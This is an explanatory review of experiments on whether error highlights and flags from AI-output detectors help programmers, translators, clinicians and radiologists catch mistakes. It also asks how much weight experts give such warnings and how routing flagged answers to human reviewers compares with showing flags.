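Even the edit-based highlights missed a fault. Deleting the highlighted extra "0" was enough to pass all the tests, but the code still failed in a special case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with these highlights submitted the code in that state, as did two of the 11 without highlights. The three averaged 6.84 minutes and the two averaged 7.53. This is at most a hint that fixing the highlighted fault led programmers to stop looking for others.

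### Highlights for translators

Translators have worked with machine output for longer than most professionals. In *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues studied 42 professional translators. In the main task, 24 of them edited machine translations from English, half working in Italian and half in Dutch. Six others had corrected the same translations beforehand, and the remaining 12 judged the quality of the results. The texts were social media posts and abstracts of biomedical papers, about 6,800 words in all.

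Three translators in each language worked without highlights. Another three saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty. The researchers measured this uncertainty by running the model ten times with random parts switched off and checking how much the probability of each word varied. A third group saw highlights from XCOMET, a detector trained on errors that people had marked. The last group saw human-made highlights on passages that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed.

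None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, and differences between individual translators affected speed far more. Sarti and colleagues compared each translator's speed with and without highlights. Of the translators who had used highlights, two thirds were up to twice as slow with them on biomedical texts, and two thirds were up to three times as fast with them on social media posts. This may be because highlights in biomedical texts led translators to check terminology, while style problems in posts were quick to fix.

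The highlights seemed to have opposite effects on how much translators edited in the two languages.

| Share of the text that translators changed | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 5% | 14% |
| Uncertainty-based highlights | 13% | 11% |
| Trained detector's highlights | 16% | 9% |
| Human-made highlights | 12% | 10% |

Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may play a part. A simpler explanation for the Dutch result is that one of the three translators without highlights changed 32% of the social media text and 19% of the biomedical text, far more than the other two. Without that person, the Dutch figure would be about 9% instead of 14%, and the apparent effect of the highlights would disappear. The Italian increase is more convincing because it appears among fast, average and slow translators.

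### Real problems and prompted edits

More editing doesn't necessarily mean that translators found more errors, because a highlight can prompt a needless change. To separate useful edits from needless ones, Sarti and colleagues compared each set of highlights with the edits of translators who had seen none, a method they call projecting the highlights. If these translators also changed the highlighted passages more often than the rest of the text, the highlights must have been marking real problems.

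The Italian translators who saw uncertainty-based highlights changed 25% of the marked text. Those without highlights changed 11% of the same text and 4% of everything else, a nearly threefold difference which suggests that the highlights did pick out problem passages. But more than half of the first group's edits to the marked text may have happened only because it was highlighted. That group also changed more of the unmarked text (11%), so either the highlights made them readier to edit or the group happened to contain heavier editors.

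In Dutch, translators changed about a fifth of the text marked as uncertain, whether or not they could see the highlights. Those who saw the highlights changed 8% of the remaining text, compared with 12% for those who didn't. The highlights could have focused their attention, but the difference could also be due to one translator in the comparison group who edited heavily.

The quality of the finished translations was just as hard to interpret. Other translators counted the errors left in a sample of 148 passages. The table gives the average number of major errors per translator.

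| Major errors remaining | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 55 | 39 |
| No highlights | 19 | 24 |
| Uncertainty-based highlights | 42 | 18 |
| Trained detector's highlights | 28 | 30 |
| Human-made highlights | 6 | 32 |

Translators with uncertainty-based highlights left the most major errors in Italian and the fewest in Dutch. Translators with human-made highlights showed the reverse pattern. The same kind of highlight is unlikely to help so much in one language and do harm in the other, so differences among the three translators in each group probably explain most of these results.

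### Thirteen serious errors

Sarti and colleagues also inserted 13 serious errors into the translations, for example by removing a "no" or swapping two numbers. Translators corrected 44% of them without highlights, 60% with either uncertainty-based highlights or the trained detector's, and 63% with human-made ones. The 16–20% gain reported in the paper is in percentage points. In relative terms, translators with highlights corrected over a third more errors than those without, or about two extra each.

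The uncertainty-based highlights marked all 13 inserted errors in both languages, while the other two kinds marked 62% to 65%. The perfect score may overstate how well these highlights detect errors, since inserted errors can favour detectors that rely on the model's probabilities. The translators still left 40% of the marked errors in place.

Some of the gain came from correcting an error that wasn't highlighted. In both languages, the human-made highlights and the trained detector's left one wrong acronym unmarked. More than half of the translators with human-made highlights corrected it anyway, compared with a quarter of those with the trained detector's and none of the six without highlights. Three wrong acronyms in the same document account for much of the overall gain, which falls to between 8 and 13 points without them. Highlights may have made translators more alert in general, or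 the groups may have differed in skill.

Most translators said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Sarti and colleagues suggest that the highlights did help but the translators didn't notice. This is plausible, since translators could easily fail to notice that they had caught two extra errors in 6,800 words, but the highlights may also have helped very little.

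### Flags on medical summaries

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested flags on a task that clinicians increasingly face, checking an AI-written summary against its source. The source was either a patient's hospital notes or a transcript of a consultation. Red flags marked summary sentences that the source didn't seem to support. Blue flags marked source sentences that seemed important but were missing from the summary. Both physicians and detectors find such omissions difficult to catch.

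The system has GPT-5 mini rate each sentence five times and averages the ratings. A source sentence gets a blue flag only if its scores for being important and for being missing from the summary each pass a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds on documents that GPT-5 had labelled. They aimed for at most 15% of summaries to contain an unsupported sentence with no flag, and for the system to miss at most 15% of omissions on average.

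Such a guarantee can require flagging much of the text. To meet the omission target on hospital notes, the current version has to flag 62% of the source sentences, so checking the flags may save a clinician little work over reading the full notes.

Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, completed 75 reviews with an earlier version, 37 of those reviews with flags. They marked important content missing from the summary, then edited the summary.

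| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that clinicians marked themselves | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that clinicians or flags marked | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Average time per review | 11.4 minutes | 11.3 minutes |

The rise to 79.0% includes every flagged omission, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The rise in omissions that clinicians marked themselves could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it varied between clinicians. One went from 70% to 71%, another from 63% to 76%, and the third from 20% to 33%.

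The flags alone covered 56.7% of the omissions, and clinicians found another 22.3% that had no flag. They must therefore have marked about two thirds of the correctly flagged omissions themselves. They may not have considered the rest important, or may have seen no need to mark text that was already blue.

There is no sign that flags improved the finished summaries. GPT-5 checked 70 of the edited summaries and found that the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. The red flags did not appear to help either, since clinicians removed or rewrote 51% of the unsupported sentences that had a red flag and 58% of those that didn't.

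According to GPT-5's labels, only 17.7% of the blue flags and 15.2% of the clinicians' own marks identified real omissions. Clinicians probably weren't wrong about 85% of the content they thought important. GPT-5 judged importance partly by what one human-written summary had included, so its labels may have been too narrow. If so, more than 17.7% of the flags probably marked real omissions.

### Citations as a warning sign

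A model's answer can also come with evidence that helps a physician decide whether to trust it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, which answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. A citation that doesn't support the answer can serve as an error flag.

Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

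No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show how much the citations contributed. CORA was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the citations, so physicians might have done better by accepting every answer.

The ratings do show how well physicians could use citations to detect errors. On those 192 questions, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found at least one supporting passage, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. If we treat a lack of support as a flag, it is a useful warning, but these figures imply that it would catch only 54% of the wrong answers. It would also flag 15% of the right answers, and 34% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

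Those missed errors were also the ones most likely to mislead. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a passage supported it. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which answers seemed well supported, so some of the difference may come from harder questions.

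Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct. They suggest testing displays that warn physicians when the search found weak evidence, or that show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

### Flags that experts have yet to test

For lawyers, such tools exist mainly as prototypes. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes one for checking summaries of witness testimony, whose transcripts can run to hundreds of pages. A language model extracts key facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers, and compares them with the summary. The display then highlights unsupported claims and lists facts the summary leaves out.

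In one example from Farzi and colleagues, a summary states that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony mentions the $10 million but not life insurance, so the tool marks the citation as insufficient. A lawyer who searched the transcript for the figure would find it and might stop checking. But Farzi and colleagues report no test with lawyers. They cite a 2021 study in which highlighting the source text behind a summary reduced legal experts' editing time, but those highlights didn't show whether a statement was wrong.

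They also argue that highlighting a possible error isn't enough, because the user still has to find the correction. Some of the programmers in the code experiment had the same complaint. One couldn't tell whether to delete the highlighted code, add to it or replace the whole line.

No one has tested the verifier for cardiology guidelines this way either. Masimov and colleagues conclude that the reliability of checking, not the quality of the original answers, now limits further improvement. At the verifier's current precision, a physician would have to dismiss about half of its flags.

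### People without medical training

Non-experts have taken part in larger experiments. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recruited 192 people with a degree but no medical job. Each person judged GPT-4o mini's answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could search the web or open links to check them. A quarter of the participants saw no sign of the model's uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on words with low token probability.

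None of the uncertainty displays improved accuracy. Participants judged 65.7% of the answers correctly without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. Shading words raised the share of answers that participants accepted from 67.4% to 73.0%, and they accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Perhaps they found a page with only a few red words reassuring.

Showing a score for each step made people check less. They opened a link for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% when no confidence signal was shown, and also searched the web less often. Checking less matters more for non-experts than it would for a physician, who can compare a doubtful claim with what she already knows.

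Physicians would not necessarily have benefited from the same displays. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't test any, and the programmers in the code experiment didn't benefit from token-probability highlights despite their training. Expertise can help someone use a flag only if the flag is informative.

### Why some flags helped

The accuracy of the highlights explains part of the difference. A rough measure of accuracy is the share of highlighted text that professionals changed when they couldn't see the highlights, divided by the share of the whole text they changed. Random highlights would have a ratio of about 1.

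| Highlights | Marked text changed | All text changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, low token probability | 23% | 21% | 1.1 |
| Code, other programmers' edits | 47% | 21% | 2.2 |
| Italian, uncertainty-based | 11% | 5% | 2.2 |
| Italian, human-made | 18% | 5% | 3.6 |
| Dutch, uncertainty-based | 22% | 14% | 1.6 |
| Dutch, human-made | 28% | 14% | 2.0 |

The token-probability highlights on code were barely better than random, so it's unsurprising that they didn't help. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the human-made highlights in Italian had a higher ratio than the edit-based highlights on code and still didn't make translators consistently faster.

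How much it helps to mark an error's exact location probably depends on the task. A programmer whose code fails a test already knows that something is wrong, so a highlight on the faulty character can save most of the search. A translator has to read every sentence anyway. Some translators who noticed that the highlights missed errors reported "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence", which is sensible if an unmarked sentence may still be wrong. The same would apply to a physician who has to read all of a short reply before sending it. Location should matter more in a long hospital record or deposition, which nobody has time to reread in full.

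Flags can help an expert find more errors only if they mark errors the expert would otherwise miss. The best highlights in the code and translation experiments came from other professionals' edits, so they mostly marked faults that professionals notice without help. These highlights could save time, but they were a poor test of whether a detector can help experts find more errors.

The blue flags on medical summaries come closer to such a test. If the clinicians and the flags had found omissions independently, together they would have covered roughly 79% to 83%, depending on whether we use the clinicians' hit rate without flags or with them. They actually covered 79.0%, so the flags marked many omissions that the clinicians would probably have missed. However, the clinicians' edits removed no more omissions than without flags.

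## Do experts give a detector's warning the right weight?

Experts may give a detector's warning less weight than its track record warrants, which is called discounting, or more, which is called automation bias. They do both, sometimes in the same experiment. To tell which is happening, we first need to know how much weight a warning deserves.

### How far a flag should move an expert

Suppose a physician correctly estimates that each of GPT-4o's exam answers has a 10% chance of being wrong. She also sees the output of the token-probability detector described earlier, which flags 87% of wrong answers and 21% of correct ones. The calculation from the earlier example of 1,000 questions shows that about 32% of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with about 2% of the unflagged ones.

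Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result for any starting point. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error. With hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*,

odds of error after a flag = odds before × *h* / *f*

odds of error without a flag = odds before × (1 − *h*) / (1 − *f*)

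For this detector, a flag multiplies the odds by about 4.1 and its absence multiplies them by about 0.16.

| Expert's own estimate that the answer is wrong | After a flag | Without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 32% | 2% |
| 30% | 64% | 7% |
| 60% | 86% | 20% |

If a physician thinks an answer is 90% likely to be right and the detector then flags it, the answer is still about twice as likely to be right as wrong. If she looks again and keeps it, she hasn't necessarily given the warning too little weight.

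The calculation is valid only if the expert and the detector err independently, given the truth. Among wrong answers, the detector must be as likely to flag the ones that fooled the expert as the ones she noticed, and its false alarms must be unrelated to hers. These conditions often don't hold. For example, if the expert notices 70% of errors and the detector flags all of those, an overall hit rate of 87% means it flags only 57% of the errors she misses. If its false-alarm rate stays at 21%, a flag on an answer she has passed should then raise her estimate of the chance that it is wrong from 10% to 23%, instead of 32%, and the absence of a flag should lower it to 6%, instead of 2%. If the detector is instead especially good at finding errors that she misses, she should give a flag on an answer she has passed more weight than the calculation does.

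Automated judges tend to share errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a judge called JEV with GPT-6 on a benchmark of about 350 items. JEV made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 24. They shared 15, whereas about five would be expected if their errors were independent.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurement of the weight that experts give to a machine. In the experiment, 227 radiologists used chest X-rays to estimate the probability of various conditions in past patients, sometimes with the AI's own probability for each condition and sometimes without it. The average opinion of five chest specialists served as the correct answer. The experiment predates 2025 and used an image classifier, so it is better evidence about how experts handle probabilities than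 about current models.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its probabilities moved their estimates towards it. Yet on average it didn't make them more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a version of Bayes' rule that allows for mistaken weights:

log of reported odds = *b* × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + *d* × log of the radiologist's own odds

The likelihood ratio is how much the AI's prediction should multiply the odds, such as 4.1 for a flag. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has *b* = 1 and *d* = 1. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88. With those weights, the physician in the exam example would move from 10% to only 17% after a flag, and to 8% without one. This example is only an illustration, because nobody has estimated the weights for exam answers.

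Underweighting alone can't explain the result, because a radiologist who adjusts in the right direction but not far enough should still benefit. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists also mistakenly treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same image.

Double counting of this kind can push an estimate the wrong way. Suppose a condition is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 50%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. If she treats that estimate as separate evidence, she raises her own, because 30% is well above 10% and seems to confirm the shadow. But the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow and is lower than hers, which may be a reason to lower her own. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although Bayes' rule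 implied they should lower them.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that ignoring the overlap would move the estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and the radiologists did become less accurate on those. They also became less accurate on another 52.4%, where the estimate would move in the right direction but could move too far. They became more accurate only on the remaining 25.1%, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

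Radiologists are right to give an AI's reading somewhat less weight when they have seen the same image, because it partly repeats what they already know. When Agarwal and colleagues allowed for this overlap, including each reader's assessment of the patient's other conditions, the estimated weight on the AI doubled from 0.26 to 0.53. That model fits the radiologists' behaviour less well, but it suggests that the lower figure overstates their stubbornness.

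### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

A 2023 experiment seems to show the opposite failing. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to sort into the standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Correct ratings | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
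|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11 readers) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5 readers) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The left-hand column shows that even when the suggestion was right, readers rated about a fifth of the mammograms differently, so the same people were rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice. The inexperienced readers' figures are consistent with following about 80% of suggestions, right or wrong. Only the very experienced group, which had five members, clearly told good suggestions from bad ones.

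The readers also had some reason to trust the suggestions. Under a standard formula called the rule of succession, someone with no prior opinion who sees ten correct suggestions out of ten should expect the next one to be correct about 92% of the time. In fact, 70% of the later suggestions were correct. Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the fall in accuracy may also have occurred because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read.

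In any experiment of this kind, even an expert who gives a machine exactly the right weight will do worse when the machine is wrong. The physician in the exam example should lower their estimate of the chance of error to 2% whenever there is no flag, including for the 13% of errors that the detector misses. Poor results on wrong suggestions therefore don't prove automation bias. To show that experts trust a machine too much, a researcher also has to measure how many correct judgments they would lose by trusting it less.

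### Physicians and language models

In one experiment, Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an answer and citations from CORA, a language model. In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and physicians switched their answer in 64.3% of them. In another 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and physicians kept their answer in 64.6% of them.

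The two percentages are similar, but physicians rejected correct advice 61 times and gave in to wrong advice 17 times. The table divides these disagreements by whether the physician thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| | Saw support | Saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which one side was right | 144 | 75 |
| CORA was the one that was right | 84% | 67% |
| Physician gave way to CORA | 75% | 25% |
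| Right advice rejected | 28 | 33 |
| Wrong advice followed | 15 | 2 |

Physicians were correct to treat missing support as a bad sign, but they gave it too much weight. When CORA's answers lacked support, it was still right twice as often as the physicians, yet they deferred to it only a quarter of the time. They also deferred somewhat less often than its record justified when its answers had support. Chanda and colleagues emphasise the danger of convincing citations for wrong answers, but in this experiment physicians lost more right answers by discounting CORA than by following it too readily.

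Whether deferring to the machine helps depends on how accurate it is. CORA was right more often than the unaided physicians, so deferring to it usually helped. In the trial of AI-trained physicians described earlier, half the recommendations in one group were wrong, and deferring was a much worse policy. Chanda and colleagues also used exam-style questions, with no real patients or consequences.

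Another trial suggests that experts give AI advice too little weight. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six written cases. All of them could use their usual references, and some could also use GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they may also have asked GPT-4 poor questions. The trial didn't measure which of these happened.

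*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found mixed results among clinicians who used an AI tool to help diagnose autism. They were right 62.5% of the time when the tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. The tool's errors seem to have misled some of them, but more than a third of their diagnoses were wrong even when the tool was right. The clinicians were slightly more confident with the tool than without it, although that difference could be due to chance, and their confidence did not rise and fall with the tool's accuracy.

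Over-following is harder to find outside the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in working clinics, in which the researchers compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. The researchers take this as strong evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the results would look much the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot, or if it had mostly written what they were going to write anyway.

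### Why experts do both

Seniority seems to have protected against bad advice in the mammography experiment. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, researchers in Germany interviewed general practice trainees, some of whom likewise thought that younger or less experienced physicians might rely too much on a language model. Three described occasions when they had been at risk of being strongly swayed by its answers. Experts with better judgement ought to give their own judgement more weight, so a senior physician who follows a machine less often isn't necessarily giving its advice too little weight.

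However, hospital records don't show a clear effect of experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, with an AI that raised an alert when it detected one. Radiologists rejected 30% of alerts in the first year and 12% by the second. Some kept rejecting half of them while others accepted nearly all, and years of experience explained little of the difference.

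The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned how reliable the alerts were, or that they stopped checking. The records don't show which, because nobody independently established which scans showed a clot. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues did find that radiologists disagreed most often if they hovered over very few or very many of the alerts. Those who hovered over 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of them, while those who hovered over 8% or 45% agreed with only 81%. The 8% group may have bypassed the AI and the 45% group may have examined it closely, in which case a rejected alert would mean something quite different in each group.

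Confidence matters because an expert has to know when to defer. The X-ray predictions helped radiologists who were unsure but hurt the performance of those who were already confident that a condition was absent. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the same experiment across 15 findings, on which the AI raised average accuracy by about half a percentage point. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more, with each standard deviation of better calibration adding another half a point. The association is modest, and with a more detailed measure of calibration it could be due to chance. If it is real, the programmers described earlier would probably benefit less from AI help, because they were about equally confident whether or not they were right.

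Accountability can make clinicians either less or more willing to follow an AI. Most of the German trainees insisted that the decision was theirs, and one said that they "would never simply adopt it or rely on it". But *Augmentation or erosion* points out that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for ignoring a right one. It cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims identifying AI as a possible factor. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether fear of being sued makes doctors willing to raise a suspicion but not to drop one. They rejected this idea because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

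The weight experts give a machine's output may depend most on whether it is an answer or a flag. CORA, GPT-4 and the mammography tool each gave an answer, which an expert can adopt with no further work. A flag only raises a doubt, and an expert who acts on it must find the fault and correct it. A busy expert therefore has a reason to accept answers and dismiss flags too easily. This would fit the translators who found highlights distracting, but few if any researchers have given the same experts a flag in one condition and a rival answer in another.

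*Augmentation or erosion* hypothesizes that physicians have more trouble telling when to accept an automated system's written diagnosis than its marks on a medical image, because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In colonoscopy, doctors can check at a glance each possible growth that a system marks on the screen, and such a system raised the share of patients in whom they found one from 40.4% to 54.8%. The review also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to AI, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general habit of taking advice.

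Experts also respond to the absence of a warning. In a small eye-tracking study that the review describes, ten breast-screening readers working unaided found 71% of a set of cancers that the AI had missed. With the AI's help, they found only 39%. A missing prompt can evidently mislead as much as a wrong one. Some drop was to be expected, because the lack of a flag from a good detector is evidence that nothing is wrong. But experts who know only what a flag means may not realise how much they are inferring from its absence.

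Experts can't give a detector's warning the right weight without knowing how accurate the detector is. When outside researchers tested a widely used American system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays, it flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of those without it. An alert should have roughly doubled a doctor's estimate of the odds of sepsis. But 88% of alerts were false, so a doctor who largely ignored them would have been closer to the right weight than one who trusted them. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the system before anyone published these figures, which doctors can't work out from seeing alerts one patient at a time.

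In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch recommended displaying a confidence level as a remedy. But the radiologists in the X-ray experiment gave the AI's probability the wrong weight even though they saw it every time and had received fifty examples and training on the AI's accuracy. When Villavicencio and colleagues tested non-experts, a score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but did not change how often they agreed with the model.

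A program could do the weighting instead. The expert would record a probability before seeing the detector's verdict, and a formula fitted to past cases would combine the two. On the X-rays, the best combination reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The gain is real but small, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that experts might adjust their reports if they knew a formula would process them.

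### Sending answers to experts instead of showing flags

A hospital or law firm can avoid much of the weighting problem by using the detector to decide which answers an expert reads. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 exam questions with 110 wrong answers and 283 flags, an expert catches 70% of the errors in the answers she reads.

| | One expert reads the flagged answers | One expert reads everything | Two experts read the flagged answers |
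|---|---|---|---|
| Answers read, counting repeats | 283 | 1,000 | 566 |
| Errors found | 67 | 77 | 87 |
| Errors read but missed | 29 | 33 | 9 |
| Errors nobody read | 14 | 0 | 14 |

An expert who reads only the flagged answers finds 87% of the errors she would find by reading everything, with 28% of the work. She would find only ten more errors in the other 717 answers, about one in every 72, compared with one in four among the flagged answers. Having a second expert read the flagged answers is a better use of the time. However, the figure of 87 assumes that the second expert misses errors independently of the first, and both would probably find the same errors difficult to spot.

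Experts also spoil fewer right answers when they read less. If the expert wrongly faults 5% of the right answers she reads and changes them for the worse, she spoils about 45 by reading everything and 9 by reading only the flagged answers. Subtracting those from the errors she corrects leaves a net gain of 32 if she reads everything and 58 if she reads only the flagged ones.

Whether to read the unflagged answers too depends on how much harm a missed error would do. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, weighs that harm against the effort of a review, and sends an item to a person when the model's score falls below a threshold. In the exam example, a flagged answer is worth reading if missing an error is worse than doing about four reviews, and an unflagged one only if it is worse than doing about 72. Reading every answer would be justified if an error could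 be a fatal dose, but not if it could only be a clumsy phrase.

Tests show that routing can clearly reduce how many cases experts must review, but the reduction depends heavily on the signal used to select cases. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a language model to judge when a change of drugs counted as a new line of treatment, and clinicians corrected its answers for the patients they reviewed. To bring the remaining error down to 5%, clinicians had to review 81.9% of patients when selecting at random, 62.2% when using the model's confidence, and 44.6% when using the researchers' own selection method. The study included only 136 patients and counted the clinician's verdict as correct by definition.

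*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* tested two signals for deciding which diagnoses an AI agent could make alone. Using how consistently it gave the same diagnosis, the agent decided 49.4% of cases alone and was right on 98.9% of them. Using the probability it assigned to its diagnosis, it decided only 22.5% alone and was right on 97.6%. In 1,000 cases, each signal would leave about five wrong diagnoses that no clinician saw, but clinicians would have to read about 506 cases with the first signal and 775 with the second. Using the probe on Indian court cases to withhold doubtful answers similarly left more than half the cases unanswered.

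Sometimes a signal seems to work only because the sample is small. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed the 40 items about which a model was least confident and found 35 correct. They also reviewed 24 other items chosen at random and found all of them correct. A useful signal would produce this pattern, but finding no errors in 24 items is also compatible with a true error rate as high as about 12%, close to the rate among the low-confidence items.

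Many calculations of this kind overstate the benefit of routing because they assume a perfect expert. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), which sends a reasoning model's hardest questions to a person, explicitly assumes that the expert answers instantly and without error. In the exam example, a perfect expert reading the flagged answers would leave 14 errors in place. An expert who catches 70% of the errors in them would leave 43, most of them in answers she had read.

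For chest X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Given how radiologists actually used the predictions, the best plan rarely showed them one. The AI decided the cases where it was confident, and radiologists read most of the others alone. If a missed diagnosis was considered serious enough, about half of all cases went to a radiologist. If radiologists had weighted the predictions correctly, the best plan would have shown them in far more cases. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether this applies to generative AI. A radiologist can read an X-ray without seeing a draft diagnosis, but an expert checking a chatbot's answer can hardly avoid seeing the answer.

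The main drawback of routing is that the expert never reads the confident errors. How much this matters depends on whether she would have caught them. If the 14 unread errors are so obscure that she would have missed them too, routing loses almost nothing. If they are mistakes that a model makes consistently but any specialist would recognise, such as an outdated treatment, she might have caught nearly all of them.

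Some organisations also use users' ratings to choose which conversations experts check. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* describes a chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease. A separate language model reads every conversation and recommends some for human review. Reviewers also read any conversation that a user rated badly, and specialists in movement disorders judge the critical ones. A bad rating doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty, so it can expose a confident error if the user notices something wrong.

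Experts can also read a random sample of the unflagged answers. In the exam example, a sample of 100 would contain two errors on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none. Repeated sampling would show how often confident errors occur and whether the detector is getting worse, but most of the errors would still reach users without an expert having read them.
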